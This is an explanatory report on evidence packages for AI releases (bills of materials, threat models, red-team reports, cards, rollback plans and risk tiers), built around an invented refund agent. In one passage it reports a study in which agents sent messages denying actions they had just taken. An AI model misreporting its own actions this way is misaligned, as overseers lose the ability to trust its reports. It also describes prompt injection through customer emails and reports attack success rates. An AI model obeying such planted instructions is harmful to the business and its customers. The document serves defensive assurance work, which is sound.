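# Evidence packages for AI system releases: bills of materials, threat models, red-team reports, model cards and rollback plans

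## What is an evidence package for an AI release?

An evidence package is the set of records that supports a decision to release one version of an AI system. The developer compiles it before the release and keeps it afterwards, so that managers, customers, regulators or auditors can check what the developer shipped, what could go wrong with it, what testing took place and how to undo the release. The records are called artefacts, and the five core kinds are a bill of materials, a threat model, a red-team report, a set of cards and a rollback plan. How much each must contain depends on the release's risk tier, which reflects the harm the system could do.

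### Models, systems and releases

Official texts use "AI model" and "AI system" almost as loosely as everyday speech does. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected definitions from academic papers and from regulators, standards bodies and other institutions. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". They traced most of the official definitions to a few documents from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and found that the wording had become less clear with each revision. They propose a clearer distinction for today's neural networks. A model is the trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts.

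The EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes much the same distinction. Under its recitals, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before it can go anywhere.

Blame can depend on where the line falls between a model and the parts built around it. Sun and colleagues recount the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

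A configuration is the exact state of all the parts, including the model version, the prompt, the tools and their permissions, and the filters. If a developer changes any of them, the result is a new configuration, even if the product keeps its name. A release makes a configuration available to users, including the developer's own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, also treats internal use as deployment.

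### The refund agent

This report uses an invented example throughout, with illustrative details and figures. An online shop builds a customer-support agent on another company's hosted model. An agent is a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The European Commission notes that an agent will typically count as an AI system under the Act, since it usually has some form of interface.

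| Part | Who runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model provider | Read the text it receives; return a reply or a request to use a tool |
| System prompt and refund policy | Shop | Give the model its standing instructions |
| Mail connector | Shop | Read customer emails and send replies |
| Order lookup | Shop | Read orders, addresses and delivery status, without changing them |
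| Refund tool | Shop, through a payment company | Pay back up to 200 euros; reject any larger amount |
| Log | Shop | Record every email, tool request, payment and reply |

When an email arrives, the shop's server combines its text with the system prompt and the refund policy and sends everything to the model provider. The model's first output is usually a request for the order record, which the server looks up and sends to the provider. The model then returns a reply for the customer, a request for a refund, or both. The refund tool checks the amount but cannot check the reason, and claims above 200 euros go to a member of staff.

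Anyone with an email account can therefore write part of the model's input. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the system follows an instruction hidden in text that it should only read as data. The shop also sends customers' names and addresses to another company's servers, and it never sees the model's weights. By Sun and colleagues' definition, a hosted service is already a small system, with an interface and perhaps the provider's own filters. But the shop can't separate the model from these other parts, so for its purposes the whole service is the model.

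### Why testing the model is not enough

The model provider will probably have tested its model and published results, and the shop would save a lot of work if it could rely on them. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it can. Many safety tests put questions to a bare model and score the answers. Inside an agent, the same model receives much longer and more complicated input and interacts with the world through other software. The paper calls its case preliminary, but several experiments from 2026 bear on it directly. They compare different versions of the surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, which controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and whether anything checks its actions.

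The experiment closest to the refund agent is Huyut's *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), set in a simulated bank. Huyut ran four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) through 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes. He scored each episode from the actions the agent executed and the messages it sent. In the basic harness, the model had the bank's manual in its prompt and called one tool at a time. Another harness made the model search for the relevant rule, and another had a second instance of the same model review each action and message before it was executed or sent.

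The model Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer and 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, so it dropped from first to last among the four models. On fee refunds, accuracy across all four models was 88% with the basic harness and 96% with the reviewer harness. But the harness made no detectable difference for another model, and the averages across models ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. A test of whether harness effects differ between models did not reach the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the change in ranking is better read as a warning than as an established result.

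The gaps are much larger with attackers involved than with Huyut's customers, who were impatient at worst. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks in a sandbox, each with a hostile instruction planted in material the agent would meet along the way. With the model GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded in 54.7% of runs in a harness called OpenClaw and 12.6% in one called Nanobot, although the agent completed more than 90% of its legitimate tasks in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost the same rate as GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, at 54.0%, but in a third harness, Hermes, the two came out at 65.4% and 23.8%. A buyer who compared them only in OpenClaw would have missed that difference. Another AI model did the scoring, so the individual percentages carry some error, but judging mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

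However, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The study scored 60,112 responses from six leading models, called directly and through three scaffolds. Average scores with two of the scaffolds were within two percentage points of the bare model's. The third lowered measured safety by 7.3 points because it split questions into sub-tasks and lost the multiple-choice options in the process, so the decline is partly due to the test's format.

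That is a good reason not to treat every software change as a safety event. But it is less useful to the shop than it might seem, because most of Gringras's items were multiple-choice questions and no agent in the study could spend money. Large changes in opposite directions also offset each other in the averages. On the same questions about flattering a user's opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the third scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. That may remain true as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

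*Boiling the Frog* (2026) defines the system under evaluation as S = (M, H, E), a model, a harness and an environment, and treats safety as a property of the combination. The refund agent's environment includes strangers' emails and a live payment account, and the model provider tested without either. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system from one part tested alone. The shop can still use the provider's results to choose a model and to decide where to test hardest.

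### What the five artefacts are for

- A bill of materials shows what is in the release. For the refund agent it lists the model version, the prompt, the policy document, the tools and the software libraries, in a form that a machine can read.
- A threat model sets out what could go wrong: what needs protection, who or what could cause harm, by which route, and which controls stand in the way. One entry for the refund agent would pair an email that carries a hidden order to pay with the 200-euro limit.
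- A red-team report records what happened when people deliberately attacked the system. It gives their methods, their successes as well as their failures, and the fixes that followed.
- The cards describe what a model, a dataset or a whole system is for and where it fails. The provider writes the model card, but the shop has to write the system card, because only the shop knows which prompt, tools and permissions it added.
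- A rollback plan explains how to undo the release. It names the earlier safe state, the events that trigger a return to it, the person who decides and the time allowed.

These documents overlap somewhat, especially the model card and the bill of materials, which both name the model. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) distinguishes them by purpose, with a card mainly documenting behaviour and intended use and an AI bill of materials putting supply-chain information into a machine-readable format.

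All five documents have to cover the same version of the system. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, by the research group TAIRC, gives the example of a developer who replaces the model but leaves the interface unchanged. The old system card still looks right, but the old test results may no longer apply. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests that auditors use cryptography to verify that the model in production is the one that went through the safety tests.

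### Claims, evidence and audits

"The refund agent resists prompt injection" is a claim. Printing it in a system card documents the claim but doesn't support it. Evidence would be a record of the attacks showing the configuration the shop tested, the emails the testers sent, the number of attempts, and what the refund tool did each time.

The kind of record matters too. In an exploratory part of the bank experiment, Huyut found that in 26% of rule violations, the agent sent a message denying the action it had just taken. Someone who read only the conversation would have marked those cases as correct refusals. So the refund agent's refusal messages are weak evidence if nobody has compared them with the payment log.

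A long evidence package can still omit what a buyer needs to know. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* describes a public agency that receives hundreds of pages from a vendor but still cannot find out which model and configuration produced the results in them, or what happens when the provider changes the model. Even good evidence falls short of proof. If, for example, 500 attacks on the refund agent fail, the shop learns something about those attacks and similar ones, but less about attacks that nobody on the team thought of.

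Evidence can provide assurance, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The ISO/IEC/IEEE international standard on the subject, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases assurance on claims supported by argument and evidence. The shop's own engineers can produce some assurance by testing their agent well, but this is not an audit. An audit is narrower and requires a qualified person, independent of those who made the claims, to check claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor may find that the shop's confidence has no good grounds.

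### Where the parts come from

The bill of materials began in manufacturing as a list of a product's parts. Software developers adopted the idea to track the components in their programs with a software bill of materials, or SBOM. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the recent extension to AI through a 2023 statement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and joint texts from the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies in 2025 and 2026. CISA reasoned that AI is software, so its models and data belong in such lists.

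Threat models and red-team exercises come from security engineering, where specialists had catalogued attack techniques long before language models existed. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting of software supply-chain practitioners in government, mentions MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that grew directly out of this earlier work and resembles MITRE's older ATT&CK framework.

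Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card in 2019 as a structured description to accompany a trained model. The system card followed when developers saw that much of the risk arises outside the model; Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea. Software operations engineers have long kept the last working version ready for rollback. The safety case comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and is an evidence-based argument, made before operation begins, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

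No single standard prescribes this five-part package, which combines pieces from several. The closest equivalents each divide the material differently. One is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European standard for the security of AI models and systems. According to the summary in arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, its principles include threat modelling, an inventory of components, and audit trails for models, datasets and prompts. AI News reports that the standard also requires recovery plans that can restore a "known good state". *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes teams that prepare for the EU's AI Act with a "compliance pack" for each system, containing threat models, red-team runs, records of fixes and an incident playbook.

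*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also comes close. Its six-phase scheme for developing agents calls for a threat model, a red-team report and rollback procedures, but its list of required artefacts has no bill of materials or model card, and the paper states that nobody has yet tested the scheme in practice. It adds that agents still lack widely accepted standards for audit logs, safety tests and architecture documentation. Participants at the government summit also complained that everybody builds bills of materials differently for AI. According to *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), existing cards and AI bills of materials mostly cover the model, its data and training, or the software components. The refund agent's authority to pay out money is not part of any of these, so the shop has to add it to the record itself.

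## How much evidence does each level of risk call for?

A tool that drafts internal memos can do less harm than one that pays out money, so its release needs less evidence. Developers usually sort releases into risk tiers and require more evidence and more senior approval for the higher tiers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) applies the same principle to human oversight of automated decisions. It calls for formal, fail-safe oversight when processing puts people's rights at high risk, and says lower-risk uses may justify lighter oversight.

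### What decides the tier

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, assesses risk by the severity and likelihood of a possible failure. Severity depends on the agent's field of use, its access to private data and outside systems, the range of actions it can take, and whether those actions are reversible. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to outside text, and its reliance on a supplier whose system the organisation can't fully inspect.

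The refund agent does poorly on most of these. One wrong refund costs at most 200 euros, but an email that tricks the agent once will probably work again, and 300 wrong refunds in a night could cost 60,000 euros (an illustrative figure). The agent reads names and addresses, and anyone can write to it. No staff member sees a refund before it goes out. The shop can try to reclaim the money, but if the agent emails one customer's address to another, the shop can't recall the email.

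The 200-euro cap counts in the agent's favour because the refund tool enforces it whatever the model requests. A system prompt instruction to be careful shouldn't count. In its advice on the agent platform OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, since guardrails in a prompt are easier to get around.

### Adding up the scores or taking the worst one

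An organisation that scores each criterion needs a rule for combining the scores. Canada's federal government adds them up. Its agencies have had to assess their automated decision systems this way since 2019, and users include the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*). The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system's percentage score determines which of four impact levels it falls into, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. One machine-learning system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored 30 points, which placed it in level I and exempted it from peer review.

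Adding up the scores can hide a severe risk. The questions about impact, which cover rights, health, income and reversibility, are worth 52 points. A system that got all 52 and no other points would score 31%, which is level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score exactly like that, but low scores for data and design can offset a high score for harm.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) instead uses an agent's worst score to set its tier. It rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, action authority, data sensitivity and reversibility, and a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. The formula also includes an average, but this never changes the result, because it can't reach its threshold of 1.5 unless some dimension scores at least 2, and one 2 is already enough for the middle tier.

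The drawback of Liu and colleagues' rule is that it puts almost nothing in the lowest tier. None of their seven example profiles falls there, not even a question-answering assistant or a code autocomplete tool. They expect the complaint that the rule is too restrictive, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That argument is convincing for irreversible harm but less convincing for long-term memory, which on its own puts an agent in the same tier as a surgical robot.

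Scoring also takes judgement, as Liu and colleagues admit. They put typical transaction agents in the middle tier and give them a 1 for action authority, although their rubric defines a 1 as "read-only or advisory" and gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. They put customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently in the top tier. The refund agent fits both descriptions, so the shop could defend either tier, but paying out money without approval looks much closer to a 3 than a 1 for action authority.

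A finer approach assigns a tier to each kind of action. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before the agent acts, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as production deployments.

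The shop could likewise let its agent answer delivery questions alone and hold some refunds for staff review. The evidence package would still have to meet the requirements of the tier for the agent's most dangerous action, because all its actions rely on the same model and inbox, and an email about a parcel can also contain an instruction to pay.

### Gates between design and live use

A release gate blocks a release unless specified evidence exists and meets specified criteria. Syed and colleagues put gates between the six phases of their lifecycle framework, and a system that fails a gate returns to the preceding phase.

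| Phase | Required artefacts | Gate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Risk assessment; record of who has authority over the agent; threat model; compliance checklist | Risk tier, applicable rules and oversight needs settled; threat model reviewed |
| Design | Architecture; tool permissions; memory policy; oversight plan; privacy assessment | Safety and privacy reviews passed; permissions and oversight plan approved |
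| Training | Record of data origins; account of alignment training; safety results | Tests passed on unseen scenarios; robustness thresholds met; data origins documented |
| Evaluation | Red-team report; benchmark results; failure analysis; privacy audit; register of residual risks | No unresolved critical failures; thresholds met; residual risks accepted by the responsible party |
| Deployment | Deployment specification; capability restrictions; monitoring set-up; incident plan | Staging tests passed; monitoring active; incident and rollback procedures in place |
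| Monitoring | Dashboards; incident logs; periodic and change-triggered evaluations | Metrics within bounds; incident rate below threshold; evaluations up to date |

The amount of evidence needed rises over four tiers of risk. Low-risk uses, such as information retrieval, may need only a light self-assessment, and moderate-risk uses need standard tests and automated monitoring. High-risk uses, where harm is significant but recoverable, need extensive structured testing and documented oversight. Critical uses, where harm is irreversible, also need formal safety analysis, independent red-teaming and a human who can step in before the harm occurs. How quickly that person must be able to act depends on the fastest credible route to harm.

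Syed and colleagues class financial account management as high-risk, so the refund agent is probably high-risk too, and the shop could do its own red-teaming. The shop doesn't train a model, so it would have to ask the provider for records to cover the third phase.

Most of these criteria mention thresholds without setting any. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey published in May, are more specific. They recommend three gates, which a release passes in order, with limits that depend on its risk:

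- **Offline.** The developer replays recorded cases, including past incidents. The new version must not bring back any top-priority failure or break any rule in the policy tests.
- **Sandbox.** The agent faces hostile, unusual and long tasks in a simulated environment where its actions have no real effects. The developer sets caps on attack success and on catastrophic events (0.1% of runs, for example) and allows no severe data leaks.
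- **Shadow or canary.** In shadow mode the agent works on real inputs while the software blocks its actions. In a canary release it acts for a small share of users, and a violation triggers automatic rollback.

In shadow mode, the refund agent would read real emails and propose refunds while staff went on deciding them.

Showing that the rate of catastrophic events is below a cap of 0.1% takes a lot of testing. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at about 3,000 runs. After 500 runs with no catastrophic events, a rate of 0.6% would still be plausible.

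The shop should also set its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the release already meets. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for agents that modify themselves, requires this. The risk tier determines the size and length of the canary release, the level of approval and the authority to roll back, all before anyone evaluates the candidate.

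The lifecycle framework is untested, and Qi and colleagues recommend their gates without reporting a trial. Staged releases do happen in practice, however. IMDA reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released two coding assistants in October 2025 to its own staff only, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. GovTech used this phase to build and red-team further controls before giving other agencies access. The phase exposed practical problems, such as faulty network settings, but IMDA gives no figures on harm prevented.

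### Three tiers and five artefacts

No standard fixes how much of each artefact a tier requires. The scale below is illustrative.

| | Lower tier: internal drafting tool | Middle tier: refund agent | Top tier: frontier model, or system that decides on people's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Model version, prompt and an automatic list of software | Also tools, permissions, data sources, refund policy and limit | Also training data and its origins, with signed build records |
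| Threat model | One page on what staff may paste in and where it goes | Every route from an email to a payment or data leak, with the control on each | Formal safety analysis, including harm to people who never use the system |
| Red-team report | One run of a standard automated test | Repeated injection attacks on the whole system, with success rates by type | Long campaign by attackers who adapt, plus a test of human override |
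| Cards | Provider's model card and a paragraph on permitted use | Full system card with limits, known failures and a contact for complaints | Model, dataset and system cards, with results for each affected group |
| Rollback plan | Switch the tool off | Rehearsed return to the last version, a stop on refunds, a named person on call | Rehearsed shutdown, plus a way to correct decisions already made |
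| Who tests | The team that built it | Staff from outside that team | An independent outside team |
| Who approves | Product manager | Heads of operations and security | Board or most senior official, and a regulator where the law requires it |

A frontier model belongs in the top column even if it takes no action by itself, because its developer can't know what others will build on it. For systems that decide on people's rights, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a working precedent. As it stood in April 2024, it required no peer review for level I systems, review by at least one qualified expert for levels II and III, and review by at least two for level IV. A human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The head of the department approved level III systems, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, approved level IV systems.

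Higher-risk tiers mostly require more of people's time. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a scheme for coding agents in regulated industries, lists eight records and requires six of them, including test results, security scans and monitoring, in all three tiers. Only the tier with the least oversight drops the named human reviewer and lets software authorise the deployment. This division seems sensible, since software can produce logs with almost no human effort.

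The shop can also give the agent less authority instead of collecting more evidence. *CAGE-1* (2026) ranks company agents by readiness and advises most enterprises to begin with agents that only retrieve information or that need human approval for every action. If staff approved each refund at first, the shop could launch with less evidence and use the records from that period to support a later release that gives the agent more autonomy.

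### Which changes call for new evidence

Evidence describes one configuration of a system, so a change to the system makes some of it out of date. IMDA recommends a light review for small prompt edits, a full one for model updates or greater autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Canadian departments must repeat their impact assessment after any significant modification, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

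**A new prompt.** Suppose the shop adds a line asking for friendlier replies. The bill of materials needs to list the new prompt version, and the rollback plan needs to list the old one as its safe state. The threat model and the cards probably still apply. The red-team results are out of date, because a friendlier agent may also be more likely to pay. A light review is enough if it includes a replay of known attacks, which Qi and colleagues consider particularly good at catching accidental damage from prompt edits. If the new prompt rewrites the refund policy, the threat model and system card need revision too.

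If the agent gets a new tool that can change delivery addresses, all five artefacts are out of date. An email can now redirect a parcel, and the 200-euro cap doesn't limit that loss. The red team has never tested this attack, and neither the bill of materials nor the system card mentions the tool. The rollback plan is also incomplete, because restoring the old software doesn't restore addresses the agent has already changed. The shop should also check whether the agent still belongs in its tier.

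**A higher refund limit.** Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 euros may change only one number in the refund tool. Measured attack success rates remain a fair guide, although attackers have more reason to try, and the shop must test the new limit. The bill of materials and system card now show the wrong limit, and the threat model and rollback plan underestimate the possible loss. If the rollback plan halts refunds after ten suspicious payments, the maximum loss on those payments rises from 2,000 to 10,000 euros. Whoever accepted the residual risk at 200 euros has to decide again or pass the decision to someone more senior.

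When **the supplier updates the model**, the shop has changed nothing and may not know about the update. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading agents, lists silent model changes by providers among the new ways in which agents fail. The red-team report now describes a different system, and the HarnessRisk experiment showed how widely attack success can differ between two models in the same harness. The model card, the bill of materials and the system card's list of known failures are also out of date. The threat model's routes from email to payment still exist, though some may be easier to exploit. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the rollback plan fails, and the only safe state may be to hand refunds back to staff. Replaying known attacks on a schedule gives the shop a chance of noticing a silent update.

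### Under-classification and wasted scrutiny

The people who assign a tier often want to ship the product, and a lower tier means less work for them. They may also set the tier too low by mistake, because they don't know that they have automated a decision. The UK's data protection regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the legal publisher Chambers, it concluded that many were probably letting software make hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that employers did not realize this.

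Some scoring rules can also set the level too low. The Canadian questionnaire tells officials who don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score, so a gap in their knowledge can lower the system's level. It also takes 15% off the risk score of any project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. A system with 90 points (53%, level III) would drop to 76.5 points (45%, level II), and at level II the directive did not require a human to make the final decision.

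Tiers can also turn into lists of documents to produce. Naik and colleagues had AI judges grade 30 public agents on a scale of zero to seven, using only the agents' code and documentation. Without evidence from actual runs, no agent could score above two. The judges gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level when they saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. The scale measures engineering maturity rather than risk, and nobody has validated its levels yet. But if risk reviews are similarly sensitive to evidence, developers may be able to change the result by choosing which files the reviewer sees.

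Applying the same requirements at every level of risk can overload reviewers. Dayos's engineers approve about 30% of tickets. If they also had to approve password resets and similar requests, they would have three times as many approvals, most of them for actions that anyone can undo. IMDA warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue and automation bias, in which people trust the machine and stop checking. Overloaded reviewers still prioritise some cases over others, but they do so informally and without recording the choice.

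That makes tiers the better option, provided that neither cheating nor honest mistakes can easily persist. Someone other than the release's owner should assign the tier, and unknown answers should count as high risk. A release that could cause irreversible harm or that controls money without supervision should have a minimum tier, whatever its other scores.

Raising the tier should also be easier than lowering it. Under *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, a security incident, an anomaly or a wider scope raises the tier at once. Lowering it takes at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from compliance staff. By the same arithmetic as for the 0.1% cap, 20 clean deployments are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%, so compliance staff need to look at more than that record. Regular audits of the lowest tier, like the ones at Dayos,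 can also find cases that never belonged there.

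## What belongs in an AI bill of materials?

A developer can't patch or roll back a part it doesn't know about, so even releases in the lowest risk tier need a list of what they contain. Most of the refund agent is ordinary software, which a software bill of materials (SBOM) describes well, but the hosted model, the prompt and the authority to pay out money are harder to fit into one.

### The ordinary SBOM

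A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a nested list with an entry for each component and for the components inside it. The US government published a baseline for SBOMs in 2021. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, issued in July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, replaces that baseline and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17.

Eight of the fields describe a component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, format and the tool that produced it. The ten new fields are the licence, the hash, the hash algorithm and seven about the SBOM. One of these seven, the generation context, records the stage of development when the author made the SBOM, because scans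 of the source code and of the finished program can find different components.

CISA also changed the rules for filling in the list. The 2021 text called only for top-level dependencies, the components a developer includes directly. The new one calls for all dependencies, including the dependencies of dependencies, so that a company can conclude that a flawed component doesn't affect it if its SBOM doesn't list that component. If a value is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. Each new version of the software needs a new SBOM. This last rule is hard to apply to cloud services, which change often. CISA admits that constantly delivering SBOMs could overwhelm suppliers and customers, and leaves the question to later work.

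The baseline covers AI software but adds no fields for models or data. For those, CISA refers to *SBOM for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026.

### The G7's fifty elements

The G7 text, written with the European Commission, expands on a concept the group set out a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. It adds 50 elements, in seven clusters, to the ordinary SBOM fields.

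| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, author's signature, version, timestamp, data format and its version, tool and its version, generation context, dependency relationship |
| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, licence, external references |
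| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, licence |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware |
| Security (4) | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy, references to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational performance |

The metadata cluster repeats CISA's nine fields about the document and adds the dependency relationship, which can show that one component includes another or is largely a modified copy of it.

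The system cluster matters most for the refund agent. Its data flow and data usage fields hold information that a list of software libraries would not contain. Under data flow, the shop would record what it sends to the model provider and the payment company. Data usage covers what happens to the information afterwards, such as whether the provider logs it or uses it to improve its models.

The model cluster identifies each model and describes its capabilities, known weaknesses, training methods and the earlier models it came from. An author should mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model file, and the version as unknown if the producer doesn't supply one.

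A dataset belongs in the bill if anyone used it at any stage of the model's life, including evaluation. The shop doesn't train any models, but its collection of test emails should have an entry. Provenance covers who contributed the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. Sensitivity covers personal, copyrighted or secret material. A dataset card can give more detail.

The last three clusters are more loosely defined. The infrastructure cluster covers libraries, frameworks and other software the system needs to run, but for hardware it only links to a separate hardware bill of materials, if one exists. Security controls include encryption, access rights and filters against prompt injection. Performance indicators include robustness scores and uptime. These figures go out of date faster than a list of parts, and a robustness score means little without the test method, so it fits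 better in the red-team report.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that the G7 list is not really a minimum. The 2021 SBOM text defined what a list must contain to serve its purpose, whereas the G7 text states that its elements "are not mandatory". They also find some elements, such as security controls, too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. For the refund agent, "Input filter, access controls" would complete that element, but a buyer still wouldn't know what the filter catches or whether anything limits the size of a refund.

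Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, alongside a full SBOM. The model fields are name, version, identifiers, an integrity reference such as a hash, licence, supplier, original creator, lineage and links to documentation. They treat separately items that are harder to state consistently, such as a dataset's country of origin, since the data may come from several.

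Companies are more likely to complete a short list, and buyers could compare the completed lists. But Friedman and Leiserson's list is about components, so it has no field for where customers' emails go. The shop could start with their 18 fields and add data flow and data usage from the G7 text.

### Two formats and a sample entry

A bill of materials needs a format that other companies' software can read. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, and advises organisations to accept either. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software-security foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks.

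Rajbahadur and colleagues were part of a working group of 92 participants that extended SPDX to AI between 2021 and 2024. The group considered 103 candidate fields, many from existing tools and documents such as model cards, and kept 36. Only five are required for a model and six for a dataset, because the group prioritised adoption over completeness. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has the new fields in an AI profile and a Dataset profile. These modules connect to the existing ones for software and licences, so one document can link a model to its training data and to the program that runs it.

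CycloneDX treats a model as another type of component. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal on GitHub for an automatic checker, maps a dataset to the component type "data" and a model to "machine-learning-model", which can hold a model card. Rajbahadur and colleagues don't present SPDX as the definitive solution, and name CycloneDX as a credible alternative. The shop will use its bill mainly to check for vulnerabilities, which slightly favours CycloneDX.

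Here is part of an entry for the refund agent. All values are illustrative.

| Element | Value | Reason or source |
|---|---|---|
| System name and version | Refund agent 1.4.0 | The shop assigns both |
| Model name and producer | Example-3, Example AI | Provider's documentation |
| Model version | Unknown | The shop requests "latest", and the provider doesn't report which version answers |
| Model hash | Unknown | The shop has no access to the weights |
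| Training data | Unknown | The provider doesn't disclose it |
| Model licence | Link to terms of service | Contract |
| System prompt | Version 27, with hash; text withheld from outside copies | The shop's own file |
| Refund tool | Version 2.1; limit of 200 euros | The shop's own code |
| Data flow | Emails and order records go to the model provider; refund requests go to the payment company | The shop's system design |
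| Data usage | Provider keeps logs for 30 days and doesn't train on them | Contract |
| Software libraries | 212 entries, each with version and hash | Automatic scan |

In CycloneDX, the model's entry could begin like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Example-3",
  "publisher": "Example AI",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "shop:model-version", "value": "unknown" },
    { "name": "shop:model-hash", "value": "unknown" },
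    { "name": "shop:training-data", "value": "unknown" }
  ]
}
```

The provider knows all three values, but the shop is the author of this SBOM, so under CISA's rule the shop should write "unknown". "Withheld" is for information that the author has but chooses not to share, such as the text of the system prompt. CISA allows authors to leave out files that contain no code, but says they may include files that matter for security. The system prompt matters for security because changing it can change what the agent pays for.

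If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the shop can fill one of the gaps by requesting a fixed version and recording it. The hash and the training data will probably stay unknown. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret, so information is often missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields anyway and record each gap as a "known unknown", partly because they hope visible gaps will push suppliers towards disclosure.

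### Searching the inventory when a flaw appears

In March 2024, a software engineer discovered a back door in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Friedman and Leiserson call it one of the most insidious supply-chain attacks of recent years. It was traced to a single contributor who is still anonymous. XZ Utils usually came with the operating system or as a dependency of other software, and few companies had deliberately chosen it, so a list of top-level components could easily have left it out.

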